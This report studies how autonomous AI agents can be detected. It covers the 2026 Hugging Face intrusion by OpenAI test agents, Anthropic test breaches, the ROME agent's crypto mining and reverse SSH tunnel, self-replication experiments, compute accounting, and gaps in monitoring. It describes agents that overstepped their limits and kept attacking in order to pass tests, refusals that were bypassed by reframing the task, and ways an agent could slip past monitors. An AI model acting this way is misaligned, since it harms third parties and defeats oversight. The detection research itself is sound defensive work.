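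Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to a company summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, gives daily totals of 3,779, 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130. More than a quarter of the actions therefore date from before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The company could not have reacted to most of these early actions as they happened, because it reconstructed them afterwards from logs on an outside server the agents had used. It retrieved only some of those logs, so the total is a minimum.

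Hugging Face's accounts of what alerted it do not fully agree. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which the company published on 16 July, says that a system that uses a language model to sort security data flagged the compromise by correlating several signals. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several layers of security software produced signals, but the alerts were rated less severe than they should have been and were not connected while the attack was running. One possible reading is that the software detected the attack early but rated the evidence too low for anyone to come in. The agents entered on a Saturday and lost access on the Monday. Hugging Face announced several improvements, including one that contacts a responder within minutes of a severe signal, "any day of the week".

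The dwell time is uncertain for the same reason. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on that same Saturday. Hugging Face wrote on a Thursday that it had detected the attack "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. The dwell time was therefore at most about two and a half days and possibly less than a day, much shorter than Mandiant's median.

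Detection still took too long. The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of linked servers, and they had copied private benchmark files by Sunday. The warning margin, which is the lead time minus the time needed to detect, attribute, decide and act, was negative whichever detection date is used. The damage was limited mainly because the agents had a narrow goal, and an intruder with the same access and a different goal could have done far more harm. The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to hacking benchmarks, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets.

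Reconstructing the attack by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face used AI models to read the logs. It tried commercial models first, but their safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that is free to download, and ran it on its own hardware. Hugging Face says the work took hours, when it would usually take days.

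### What OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI had three earlier chances to recognize the problem. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and also saw unauthorized internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' heavy activity brought down an internal service, and responders found the next day that someone had taken administrator control of it. They repaired the service and reported the flaw to its maker. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

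Software raised two of these alarms and people investigated both, so faster alerts alone would not have solved the problem. The June alert was easy to dismiss because ExploitGym tests hacking, and a hacking agent might sweep ports in a harmless run too. By itself, the alert had a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Access to the open internet was much more informative, because the agents were not supposed to have it. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders handling the July incident were unaware of the message board and of what the agents' communication meant. OpenAI failed to combine observations from different teams, much as Hugging Face's software had failed to combine signals from different systems.

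A monitoring tool finally exposed the agents on 19 July, when it detected unusual use of OpenAI's internal accounts. The alert concerned attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure that had not contributed to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to realize what its models had done. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An intruder with such credentials may be able to interfere with later alerts.

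OpenAI says that its current monitoring, in which AI models read the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so the case is a poor test of how well they would detect a new one. A rule change may matter more, because staff are now expected to pause an activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, this would have put the burden of proof on the people who wanted the run to continue.

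### Why attribution took longer than discovery

Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion by 13 July but did not learn who was behind it until 20 July. By 16 July it had more than 17,000 logged events and had correctly concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, apparently one built on software for security research. It did not know which model was involved. Its statement describes an "attacker" who might have used a commercial model with its safety rules broken or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. The agents' behaviour showed that they were software, but not whose software they were or whether a person had sent them.

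The commands had reached Hugging Face through accounts and servers belonging to uninvolved people, so tracing the commands led to those people instead of the source. OpenAI had the rest of the evidence but did not suspect its own involvement. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

While following up the alert of 19 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and made a routine request that Hugging Face replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account that OpenAI's agents had used for storage. Any one of these matches might have had another explanation, but together they left little doubt that the break-in was linked to OpenAI's agents.

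OpenAI could probably have found the link on 17 July if it had searched its records for contact with Hugging Face. AI researchers download material from the site all day, so a search for the name alone would have returned mostly ordinary traffic. But test agents uploading files through strangers' accounts should have stood out.

A week without knowing who carried out an attack can be dangerous, because somebody may blame the wrong party. Schneier, a security expert, says the same attack by a Chinese company's model would be an international crisis. In the RAND exercise, players who suspected China regarded a cyberattack as an act of war. Hugging Face avoided that risk by saying publicly that it did not know which model was responsible.

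### Breaches that developers found in old records

The Hugging Face case prompted other developers to review their past evaluations. Nine days after OpenAI took responsibility, Anthropic reported that its review of 141,006 past evaluation runs had found three incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the incidents involved six runs and three models: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. An outside partner had hosted the tests. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

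In one of the incidents, Mythos 5 was solving a hacking exercise when it found instructions that told developers to install a software package that did not exist. It created a package with that name and published it on a public site, where it was available for about an hour. The package ran on 15 computers whose owners had nothing to do with the test. In its written reasoning, the model remarked that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that the setting was staged. The computers' owners could not have known this, and in their logs the package would have looked like an ordinary installation or, on closer inspection, a criminal's attack.

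The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found it about three months later, in July. Dwell time is the wrong measure here, because a test run ends long before anyone reviews it. The delay still matters for warning, because a developer can't fix the cause until it knows about the incident. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that nobody was monitoring the agents in real time in any of the summer's cases.

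Axios reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during tests before release. The Indian organizations that AI models reached later in 2026 also learned of it from the AI provider. The email-copying scripts that OpenAI disclosed in November never ran, so they could not have left traces on any outside network. On the public record, developers have found more of these breaches through their reviews than victims have detected themselves. Hugging Face is the main exception, and the Institute for Security and Technology suggests that detection may have been easier there because the company uses AI in its own defences. A dental practice or a town council would have been less likely to detect such a breach.

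In these reviews, a developer can search only the runs it recorded, and only for behaviour it knows how to recognize. Anthropic's count of six runs is therefore a lower bound for its own tests, and it does not cover customers' use of the same models.

### A campaign that people directed

An AI agent can carry out most of an intrusion against a target it did not choose. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. The company investigated for ten days, banned the accounts it identified and warned the affected organizations. In November it attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

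The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few. Its operators told Claude that it worked for a security firm and was carrying out defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from scanning a network to breaking into it. At its peak, Claude made several requests per second. It also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a secret discovery.

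GTG-1002's campaign and the one against Hugging Face would have looked similar from inside a victim's network, because in both, software worked faster than people can and mixed useful steps with errors. But GTG-1002's operators chose targets for Claude, whereas OpenAI had given its agents a test to pass and nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Anthropic could quickly tell where the goal came from because the group used ordinary customer accounts, so its instructions were in Anthropic's own records. Outsiders could not check much of this because Anthropic published no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own logs.

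### Signs of an autonomous agent

*Signals in the Noise*, by Sarah Bollinger and four co-authors, is an attempt to list signs that might reveal an autonomous agent. It appeared on 23 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers reviewed literature from several fields and interviewed 14 practitioners from areas including AI security, cyber defence, weapons programme monitoring and human rights investigation. The interviews followed the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it.

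The study considers two kinds of threat: an agent that escapes and acquires resources for itself, and an agent that an institution has deployed but that goes beyond what its operators intended. The researchers regard the second as the nearer danger. They cite a case from December 2025, when a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, assigned a routine repair, deleted a live system to rebuild it and caused a 13-hour outage. Intrusion alerts would be little use in that case because the agent already had permission to be in the system.

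The study rates 12 observable traces by how feasible they are to monitor and how much they would reveal. Only three interviewees advised on behaviour. They distrusted timing, since people can easily imitate a machine's rhythm with a script and an agent can slow down. As signs of an agent, they preferred excessive thoroughness, meaning doing far more than the task requires, and skill out of proportion to the goal. The researchers say they had no confirmed real incident on which to test these opinions. The Hugging Face attack and GTG-1002 provide a first, rough comparison.

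| Sign | Value according to *Signals in the Noise* | Hugging Face attack | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonstop or very fast activity | Low | Present | Present |
| Far more work than the task requires | High | Present, but clearest in OpenAI's records | Not apparent |
| Skill out of proportion to the goal | High | Present | Absent, because the targets were worth spying on |
| Odd decisions | Medium | Present | Present |

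The interviewees were right about timing. The actions that Hugging Face recovered average one every 22 seconds over the whole attack and one every 11 seconds on the busiest day, and a simple script could act faster. GTG-1002 worked faster than the Hugging Face attacker, with people in charge. Speed can help distinguish software from a person at a keyboard, but it is almost no help in telling whether anyone is directing the software.

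The agents did show thoroughness, but Hugging Face, the victim, could not see the best evidence of it. Most of the 17,600 actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, and according to Elastic the agents repeated actions that had already worked. Hugging Face could see this, but automated scanning tools also fail constantly, and agents working in parallel may not know what the others have done. OpenAI's records contain a stronger example. Many of the agents had already obtained the correct answers to their tests, wrongly believed that these would not be enough, and kept attacking Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

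The most useful sign was skill out of proportion to what the agents looked for. They exploited previously unknown flaws and then, as Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf told the *Wall Street Journal*, browsed cybersecurity datasets, ignoring anything that a human thief could sell. This sign makes an ordinary criminal much less likely, but it is not conclusive, because a person might also want the answers to a benchmark, perhaps to make a product look better than it is.

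A mismatch between an intruder's skill and its goal is a sign of an AI agent only when the goal is trivial. It was the most useful sign in the summer's cases, where the agents were narrowly focused on passing tests. It would probably be missing in the case that people worry about most, a misaligned system seeking power. Such a system would steal money, credentials or compute, which criminals and spies also want, so its skill would fit its goal.

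Elastic lists further clues that Hugging Face's responders noticed. The agents made expert moves and then issued malformed or pointless commands, took routes that no person would choose, and ran searches containing the names of benchmarks. Some of these clues also appeared in the GTG-1002 campaign, so they are better evidence that a language model was involved than that it acted alone. They may also become rarer as models improve. Elastic recommends using them as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking anything.

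The errors also cause trouble for investigators. A co-author of a post-mortem on the incident, writing for the security training organization SANS, warns that agents unintentionally fabricate large amounts of evidence, so an investigator can reconstruct steps that never happened. He advises restoring machines from clean copies rather than trying to retrace steps that an agent may have made up.

*Signals in the Noise* describes network traffic as the most promising sign outside the agent's own behaviour. An agent that relies on an advanced model has to send each step of its reasoning to the servers running that model, and only a few cloud providers run such models. Monitoring connections to those providers might therefore reveal an agent operating from an unexpected place. This monitoring would not have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running the agents on its own infrastructure, where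 such traffic looks normal. It suits the GTG-1002 case better, where the provider itself raised the alarm. An agent that had copied its model onto other machines would also escape this check, leaving its use of computing power as the remaining sign.

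## Computing power that nobody can account for

A misaligned system would need computing power to keep working after its developer switched it off, or to run more copies than its developer intended. Somebody would own the chips it used and pay for their electricity. The system could get this computing power by copying its weights onto other machines, using an account with a company that serves models over the internet, or misusing the machines it already runs on.

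None of this has to be expensive at first. *Signals in the Noise* estimates that a very active agent using a commercial model might generate 5 million tokens (word fragments) a day for about $75. Running thousands of copies would take far more compute. Compute accounting, which matches the available compute against the work that people authorized, might reveal a system operating at that scale.

### The equation and its errors

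The basic calculation is a subtraction:

unexplained compute = capacity − authorized jobs − idle time − known losses

Each term is a number of accelerator-hours. One accelerator-hour is one accelerator (a chip specialized for AI, such as Nvidia's H100) available for one hour.

| Term | What it covers | Who holds the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Installed accelerators multiplied by hours | The chips' owner |
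| Authorized jobs | Hours spent on approved work | The cloud provider knows what ran, but only the customer knows what it approved |
| Idle time | Hours in which chips had no work | The cloud provider |
| Known losses | Hours lost to faults, repairs and restarts | The data centre's operator, and customers whose jobs failed |

The electricity supplier can independently check the total because it meters the power entering the site. An AI developer that owns its data centre may hold every other figure itself. If it rents, the figures are spread across several companies, and none of them can do the whole subtraction alone.

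A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has a capacity of 2.4 million accelerator-hours a day. Suppose its records for one day show 1,920,000 hours of authorized jobs, 288,000 idle hours and 144,000 hours of known losses. The remaining 48,000 hours, or 2 percent of capacity, are unexplained. That is as much as 2,000 accelerators provide in a day. A May 2026 paper on AI self-replication gives rental prices of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s. At those prices, the unexplained hours would be worth $120,000 to $192,000.

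If the records are only accurate to within 2 percent, however, the remainder could also be zero. Errors of that size can easily build up. If the figures for jobs, idle time and losses are each off by 1 percent of capacity, independently of one another, the typical error in the remainder is about 1.7 percent of capacity (√3 times 1 percent). Losses alone can be large. Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 accelerators. It considered effective training time above 90 percent a good result, which still allows losses of up to 10 percent.

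The number of copies that 2,000 accelerators could run depends on the model. A cybersecurity director interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* said that frontier-capable systems need at least 8 to 16 accelerators, and that some "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, need 72 or more. The smaller models in the table are from the self-replication paper.

| Model | Accelerators per copy | Copies on 2,000 accelerators |
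|---|---|---|
| Frontier model, large mixture of experts | 72 or more | 27 at most |
| Frontier model, standard setup | 8 to 16 | 125 to 250 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, a freely downloadable Chinese model | 2 | 1,000 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, a smaller relative | 1 | 2,000 |

One copy can usually handle many requests at once, so the number of agents at work could be several times higher.

Subtracting totals is therefore too crude to find a small group of copies, since a single frontier copy on eight accelerators takes up 0.008 percent of this cluster. Inspecting individual machines works better. If the cluster has 12,500 servers with eight accelerators each, the missing 2,000 accelerators would fill 250 servers. An inspector who picked 150 servers at random and matched every running program to an approved job would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. To have the same chance of finding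 a single copy on one server, the inspector would have to check 95 percent of the cluster. Only software could do that, and it would have to run where the intruder could not alter it.

### Tests of self-replication

Researchers can partly test whether an AI system could take over outside machines and run itself there. The most complete test so far is *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organization Palisade Research. The researchers instructed agents to break into a server, find its login details, and install a working copy of a model along with the software and instructions that make it an agent. They built each target server with one deliberate flaw and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

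| Model that did the work | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. The percentages also leave out runs in which a model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. Counting those runs, it produced a working copy only 15 percent of the time. Refusals are a weak safeguard, because Air and colleagues could often get around them by describing the task as a hacking contest or a safety test.

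For most of the models, breaking into the server was easier than copying themselves to it. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the server in 64 percent of the runs it did not refuse, but usually failed afterwards, often because the agent it had assigned to do the copying never found the model's files. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B received one prompt on a machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next target. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

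These results overstate what the models could do outside the test. The servers had no intrusion detection, they stored login details where real ones rarely would, and the prompt gave the target's name. A real agent would also have to find a vulnerable server with suitable accelerators, which Air and colleagues think would probably be the main bottleneck. On a busy server, the owner's jobs would slow down or crash if an intruder's model took the memory they needed, so the copies would be safest on idle machines.

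Copying Qwen3.5-122B's weights would also leave traces on the receiving server: a transfer of about 119 gigabytes, a new program for running models, and unusual accelerator use. These may be hard to spot because AI companies move and run models every day, and the agents used four different methods of transfer. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to Mandiant's 2024 report, which Air and colleagues cite.

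Limiting how fast data can leave a network would lengthen the lead time. Sending 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes at a billion bits per second and 11 days at a million. Such a limit can protect a developer's secret weights, but it doesn't help with models that anyone can download. In some runs, the agents discovered on their own that Hugging Face offered the same weights and downloaded them from there.

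All of these agents had orders to replicate, so the tests measure capability. Evidence that models are inclined to replicate is more mixed. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which recorded no spontaneous attempts even as its measure of replication ability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. They also cite experiments in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when researchers gave them a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a scenario of this kind, in which an agent has to keep a service running while an automated process keeps shutting parts of it down. A model that copies itself in that situation may only be trying to keep the service running in the most obvious way.

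### The ROME case

The best-known report of an AI agent taking computing power for a purpose nobody had given it comes from the agent's developers, a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. *Let It Flow* (Weixun Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a technical paper about how they built ROME, a programming agent. They trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. During training, ROME could run code on Alibaba's cloud servers.

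Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing long calculations. Staff treated it as an ordinary security incident. They suspected misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or a break-in by an outsider, both common problems that could have produced the same alerts.

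The violations then recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The team compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The matching times alone would be weak evidence, because an agent in training runs code for much of the day. The logs of those episodes were stronger evidence, because they showed the agent starting the commands that led to the traffic, although no task included or required them.

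Wang and colleagues report that the agent had diverted accelerators from training to mining. It had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside a network that lets an outside computer send commands back in. Firewalls that block only incoming connections do not stop such a tunnel. The team calls these acts "instrumental side effects" of training an agent to use tools. They responded by building training tasks with hidden hazards and showing the model safe ways to complete them.

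It is unclear how far the agent acted on its own. A tunnel needs a computer at the other end to accept it, and mined coins have to go to a digital wallet. Wang and colleagues do not identify the outside computer's owner or a wallet, or say how many accelerators were involved or how much was mined. Much of ROME's training material came from public code repositories, where criminals sometimes hide mining software. If the agent had installed a contaminated package, it would also appear in the logs as having started the command. This explanation would be much more likely if the wallet belonged to a known criminal group, but if the agent had created the wallet itself, it would be hard to deny that it had set out to mine.

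Later coverage adds little evidence. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes an agent "attempting" to mine, which is more cautious than its headline. OECD's public incident monitor also lists the case, as *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026). AI wrote that summary, and its reason for classifying the case refers to a wrongful-death lawsuit about a chatbot. Both the article and the entry rely on the original paper, so the three count as one source.

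The ROME case also shows a flaw in the accounting equation. The mining ran on accelerators that the team had assigned to training, so a record of assigned hours would have listed the stolen time under authorized jobs and left no remainder. To catch it, the team would have had to compare those hours with the amount of training they produced. Wang and colleagues write that they were first alerted by the security system, not the training measurements.

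### Ordinary mining theft

Most unexplained computing is the work of ordinary criminals, who have for years broken into cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the owner's expense. When Google examined 50 recently compromised accounts on its cloud service in 2021, it found mining in 86 percent of them. In 58 percent, the mining software was on the machine within 22 seconds of the break-in, so thieves using simple scripts were already routinely working faster than a person could.

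Someone with access to the machine can distinguish mining from running a language model. Mining software needs little data, contacts a network of other miners and keeps the chip constantly busy. A copy of a language model first needs a large file of weights, which fills the accelerator's memory, and then works in bursts as requests come in. These differences show what the chip is doing, but not who wanted it done. ROME's traffic matched the mining pattern, and a misaligned system that needed money might also choose to mine.

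A repaired flaw is poor evidence that an AI agent has taken over a server, because human intruders also repair the flaws they use. An interviewee in *Signals in the Noise* proposed it as another way to tell the two apart, since an AI agent would probably make the repair to keep other intruders out. The study says this has no direct analogue in human behaviour, but mining gangs routinely delete their rivals' software, and in January 2020 the security company FireEye described an intruder who removed other people's miners from Citrix servers and then blocked further attacks through the same flaw.

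Stealing access to AI models has also become a business. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described criminals who used stolen cloud passwords to run commercial language models, which could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. This is harder to distinguish from an AI agent acting for itself, because in both cases the victim sees unauthorized use of a language model on its account.

Owners who find unexplained mining on their computers should assume a thief is responsible unless they also run AI agents that can execute code. Those who do should compare the times of the mining with the agents' logs, as the ROME team did. In either case, the first response is to cut off the connection and replace the passwords, so owners can act before they know whether a thief or an agent is responsible.

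### Bills and anomaly alerts

A customer who pays by the hour will eventually see unauthorized use on its bill, and large thefts are easy to spot this way. A copy of Qwen3.5-122B on two rented H100s costs $120 to $192 a day, which a small business such as a dental practice would notice. A company that spends $1 million a month on cloud services would see its bill rise by only about half a percent. Delay is as much of a problem as size, because a system can copy itself in an hour and the monthly bill can arrive weeks later. Cloud providers offer daily spending alerts, which help if the customer has set a sensible limit and reads the alerts.

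Checking bills doesn't help when the intruder uses machines that the victim owns, since the only extra charge is for electricity. It also doesn't help when the AI system pays for its own computing power through an account that nobody else is watching.

More general alerts for unusual activity have a poor record. *Signals in the Noise* cites an AI security engineer who said that years of attempts to flag abnormal server behaviour automatically had never really succeeded, and that human-written descriptions of known threats had worked better. The ROME case roughly fits this pattern, since a firewall recognized the traffic of an old type of crime.

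### Customer checks at cloud providers

To rent compute openly, a misaligned system would have to get past any checks the provider makes on new customers, which banks call "know your customer" checks. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes these checks more important for foreign data centres that use American AI chips.

The rule is about China and other countries under US arms restrictions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in those countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip capability. The supplier is expected to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns them, and to treat a refusal to share this information as a red flag. The Vanguard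 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. The threshold applies to the combined total across linked data centres, so a customer cannot avoid it by splitting work between buildings.

These records could help investigators find out who is renting computing power to an AI system, but the rule would rarely stop the system from renting it. 750 H100s could run 93 copies of a frontier model, at eight accelerators per copy. The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a shell company in an unrestricted country would pass. A better identity check would still fail if the system had stolen an existing customer's account or hired a person with genuine documents to open one. People hired this way may not know that they are working for an agent, as the tasks on RentAHuman showed.

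Checks that continue after the account opens would be more useful. A provider could ask why a customer that registered as a small web shop is suddenly renting 64 accelerators around the clock. Innocent explanations include a new product or a careless employee, and a short call would usually establish whether one of them applies.

### The location of the chips

To combat smuggling, American lawmakers have proposed that advanced chips should be able to verify their own location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes a researcher who says that shipments to China range from a handful of chips to 10,000 at a time, usually through a company in a third country that then disappears.

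One method measures how long a chip takes to answer. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time limits the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem nearer, the smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from closer to the server.

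The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to determine where chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reported in mid-November 2026 that the Senate was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. The semiconductor industry's association had called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia has since said it will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which already covers more than 100,000 accelerators, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

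*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, separates checks on where chips are, who uses them and what they are used for. Only the last would detect a misaligned system directly. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that a chip can stay where it should be while somebody in another country uses it. The same is true if the user is an AI agent. Location checks would improve the capacity term of the equation by showing which chips are unaccounted for. An unregistered data centre full of smuggled chips would be a good place for an AI system to run, since nobody there reports computing use to outsiders. But the bill would not let anyone switch off a chip found in the wrong place. Foster plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require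 each advanced chip to check its licence before it connects.

### Power draw

Power readings are harder to falsify than server logs. An intruder who controls a server can make its logs show it as idle, but a busy H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts, and a separate meter on the rack would record that. Power readings are therefore most useful for checking whether servers logged as idle really are.

They are much less useful for checking authorized jobs. Mining and training can both run a chip near full power, so ROME's mining would probably not have changed the reading much. The electricity supplier cannot see enough detail either. The 2,000 missing accelerators in the example would draw about 1.4 megawatts, while all the accelerators together would draw 70 and the whole site would draw more. Changes in cooling with the weather could easily hide a difference of that size. One copy of a frontier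 model running on eight chips would draw 5.6 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles.

A government could still look for large undeclared data centres by checking electricity use. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of accelerators. If a site used much more electricity than its declared chips could draw, inspectors would have a reason to visit. The excess could come from undeclared chips or from an inefficient cooling system.

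### Traffic to the companies that serve frontier models

*Signals in the Noise* describes watching traffic to the few cloud providers that run frontier models as "the single most reliable" way to detect an agent at present. It predicts that this chokepoint will narrow because rising hardware prices make it more expensive to run models at home.

The evidence for this claim is thin. The phrase came from one interviewee, the cybersecurity director, in a chapter based on four interviews. The study's summary table rates the method high in value but only medium in feasibility. The study presents the method as open to outsiders, although most of the relevant traffic is visible only to network operators, intelligence agencies and the providers. The study acknowledges that so many legitimate programs now contact these providers that a connection means little unless its scale or timing is unusual.

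Eight to 16 accelerators fit in one or two servers, which thousands of companies own and anyone with enough money can rent, so the hardware figures do not establish a chokepoint either. An agent must go to OpenAI or Anthropic for their best models because those companies keep the weights secret. If it can manage with a model that anyone can download, or has stolen secret weights, it does not need to contact them.

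Air and colleagues' experiment shows that this is already possible for some tasks. Their Qwen replicas ran entirely on the captured machines and sent nothing to a model provider. The smaller Qwen model, running on a single accelerator, produced working copies as often as GPT-5.4 did. One software engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* called models on consumer hardware "really not that smart". That may still be true of a home computer costing less than $5,000, but an intruder would not be limited to home computers. The comparison with GPT-5.4 used easy targets, and a local model might fail at a long campaign that a frontier model could sustain. In that case, monitoring model providers would catch the most capable agents but miss the ones that are easiest to keep running.

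Spreading the work over many accounts is a second way around the chokepoint, and the study did not test it. A group of 1,200 agents, about as many as OpenAI had running in July 2026, would cost $90,000 a day at $75 per agent, and a single account spending that much should attract attention. If every agent had its own account, each would look like an ordinary busy customer. A provider could still link the accounts if they shared payment cards, internet addresses or similar instructions, much as platforms link fake social media profiles. Linking them is harder when the accounts are stolen from unrelated people, or when the agents work through software companies that each pass on the requests of hundreds of clients. Some providers also let business customers switch off logging of their requests and responses, which removes the most useful evidence.

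The providers' own records are still the best place to look for an agent that uses a closed frontier model, as Anthropic's discovery of the GTG-1002 campaign suggests. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they would find an agent that spreads its activity across many accounts. The companies could measure this by having a test team run one group of agents through a few hundred accounts, without warning the staff who look for abuse, and recording how many of the accounts the staff link together and how long that takes.

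## Purchases and gene-synthesis orders that point to weapons work

Even an AI system running on stolen servers needs physical goods to build a weapon, and the people who sell, ship or receive them may notice that something is wrong. Governments have relied on this for decades to find nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, with mixed results. More recently, companies that make DNA to order have begun checking for suspicious orders.

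### How a purchase becomes a warning

Most of what a weapons programme buys is dual-use, meaning that it also has civilian uses. Groups of exporting countries agree on control lists of the items that matter most. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear goods, and the Australia Group covers chemical and biological ones. A company exporting a listed item usually has to apply to its government for a licence and state who will use the item and for what. Officials compare the application with intelligence reports and lists of banned buyers. Many countries also have a catch-all rule that requires a licence even for an unlisted item if the seller knows that the buyer wants it for a weapon of mass destruction.

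The system depends heavily on sellers being suspicious. The US Commerce Department publishes red flags for exporters, such as a customer who won't say what a product is for, orders equipment that doesn't suit their business, or turns down the training that normally comes with a machine. All of these can be innocent. A buyer that already owns the same machine, for example, may not want training. A red flag is a reason to ask questions, and a seller who gets poor answers can decline the sale and report it. Officials can also run an end-user check, visiting the buyer to see whether the item is where it should be.

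Customs officers who inspect goods and banks that process payments learn little about what a purchase is for. A customs declaration may give only a broad product category, and a bank often knows the amount of a payment but not what was bought. Biological samples are especially hard to identify by eye. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that US border officers can seize suspect material but have no standard protocols for identifying it, and attributes the country's past interceptions more to luck than to design.

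Several purchases that look harmless individually can be suspicious together. Suppose a weapons programme needs five ordinary items, and a weapons maker is three times as likely as another customer to buy each one. Each seller sees only one sale, with a likelihood ratio of 3, which hardly justifies following up. An analyst who saw all five purchases could multiply the ratios to get 243, if the purchases could be treated as independent. If one buyer in a million is making a weapon, the probability that this buyer is making one would rise to about 1 in 4,000.

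In practice the purchases are not independent. Ordinary laboratories buy the same five items together, so the combined ratio may be little more than 3. The purchases are much more informative when they don't fit the buyer, for example when a company with no laboratory buys everything needed to equip one.

### Aum Shinrikyo's chemicals

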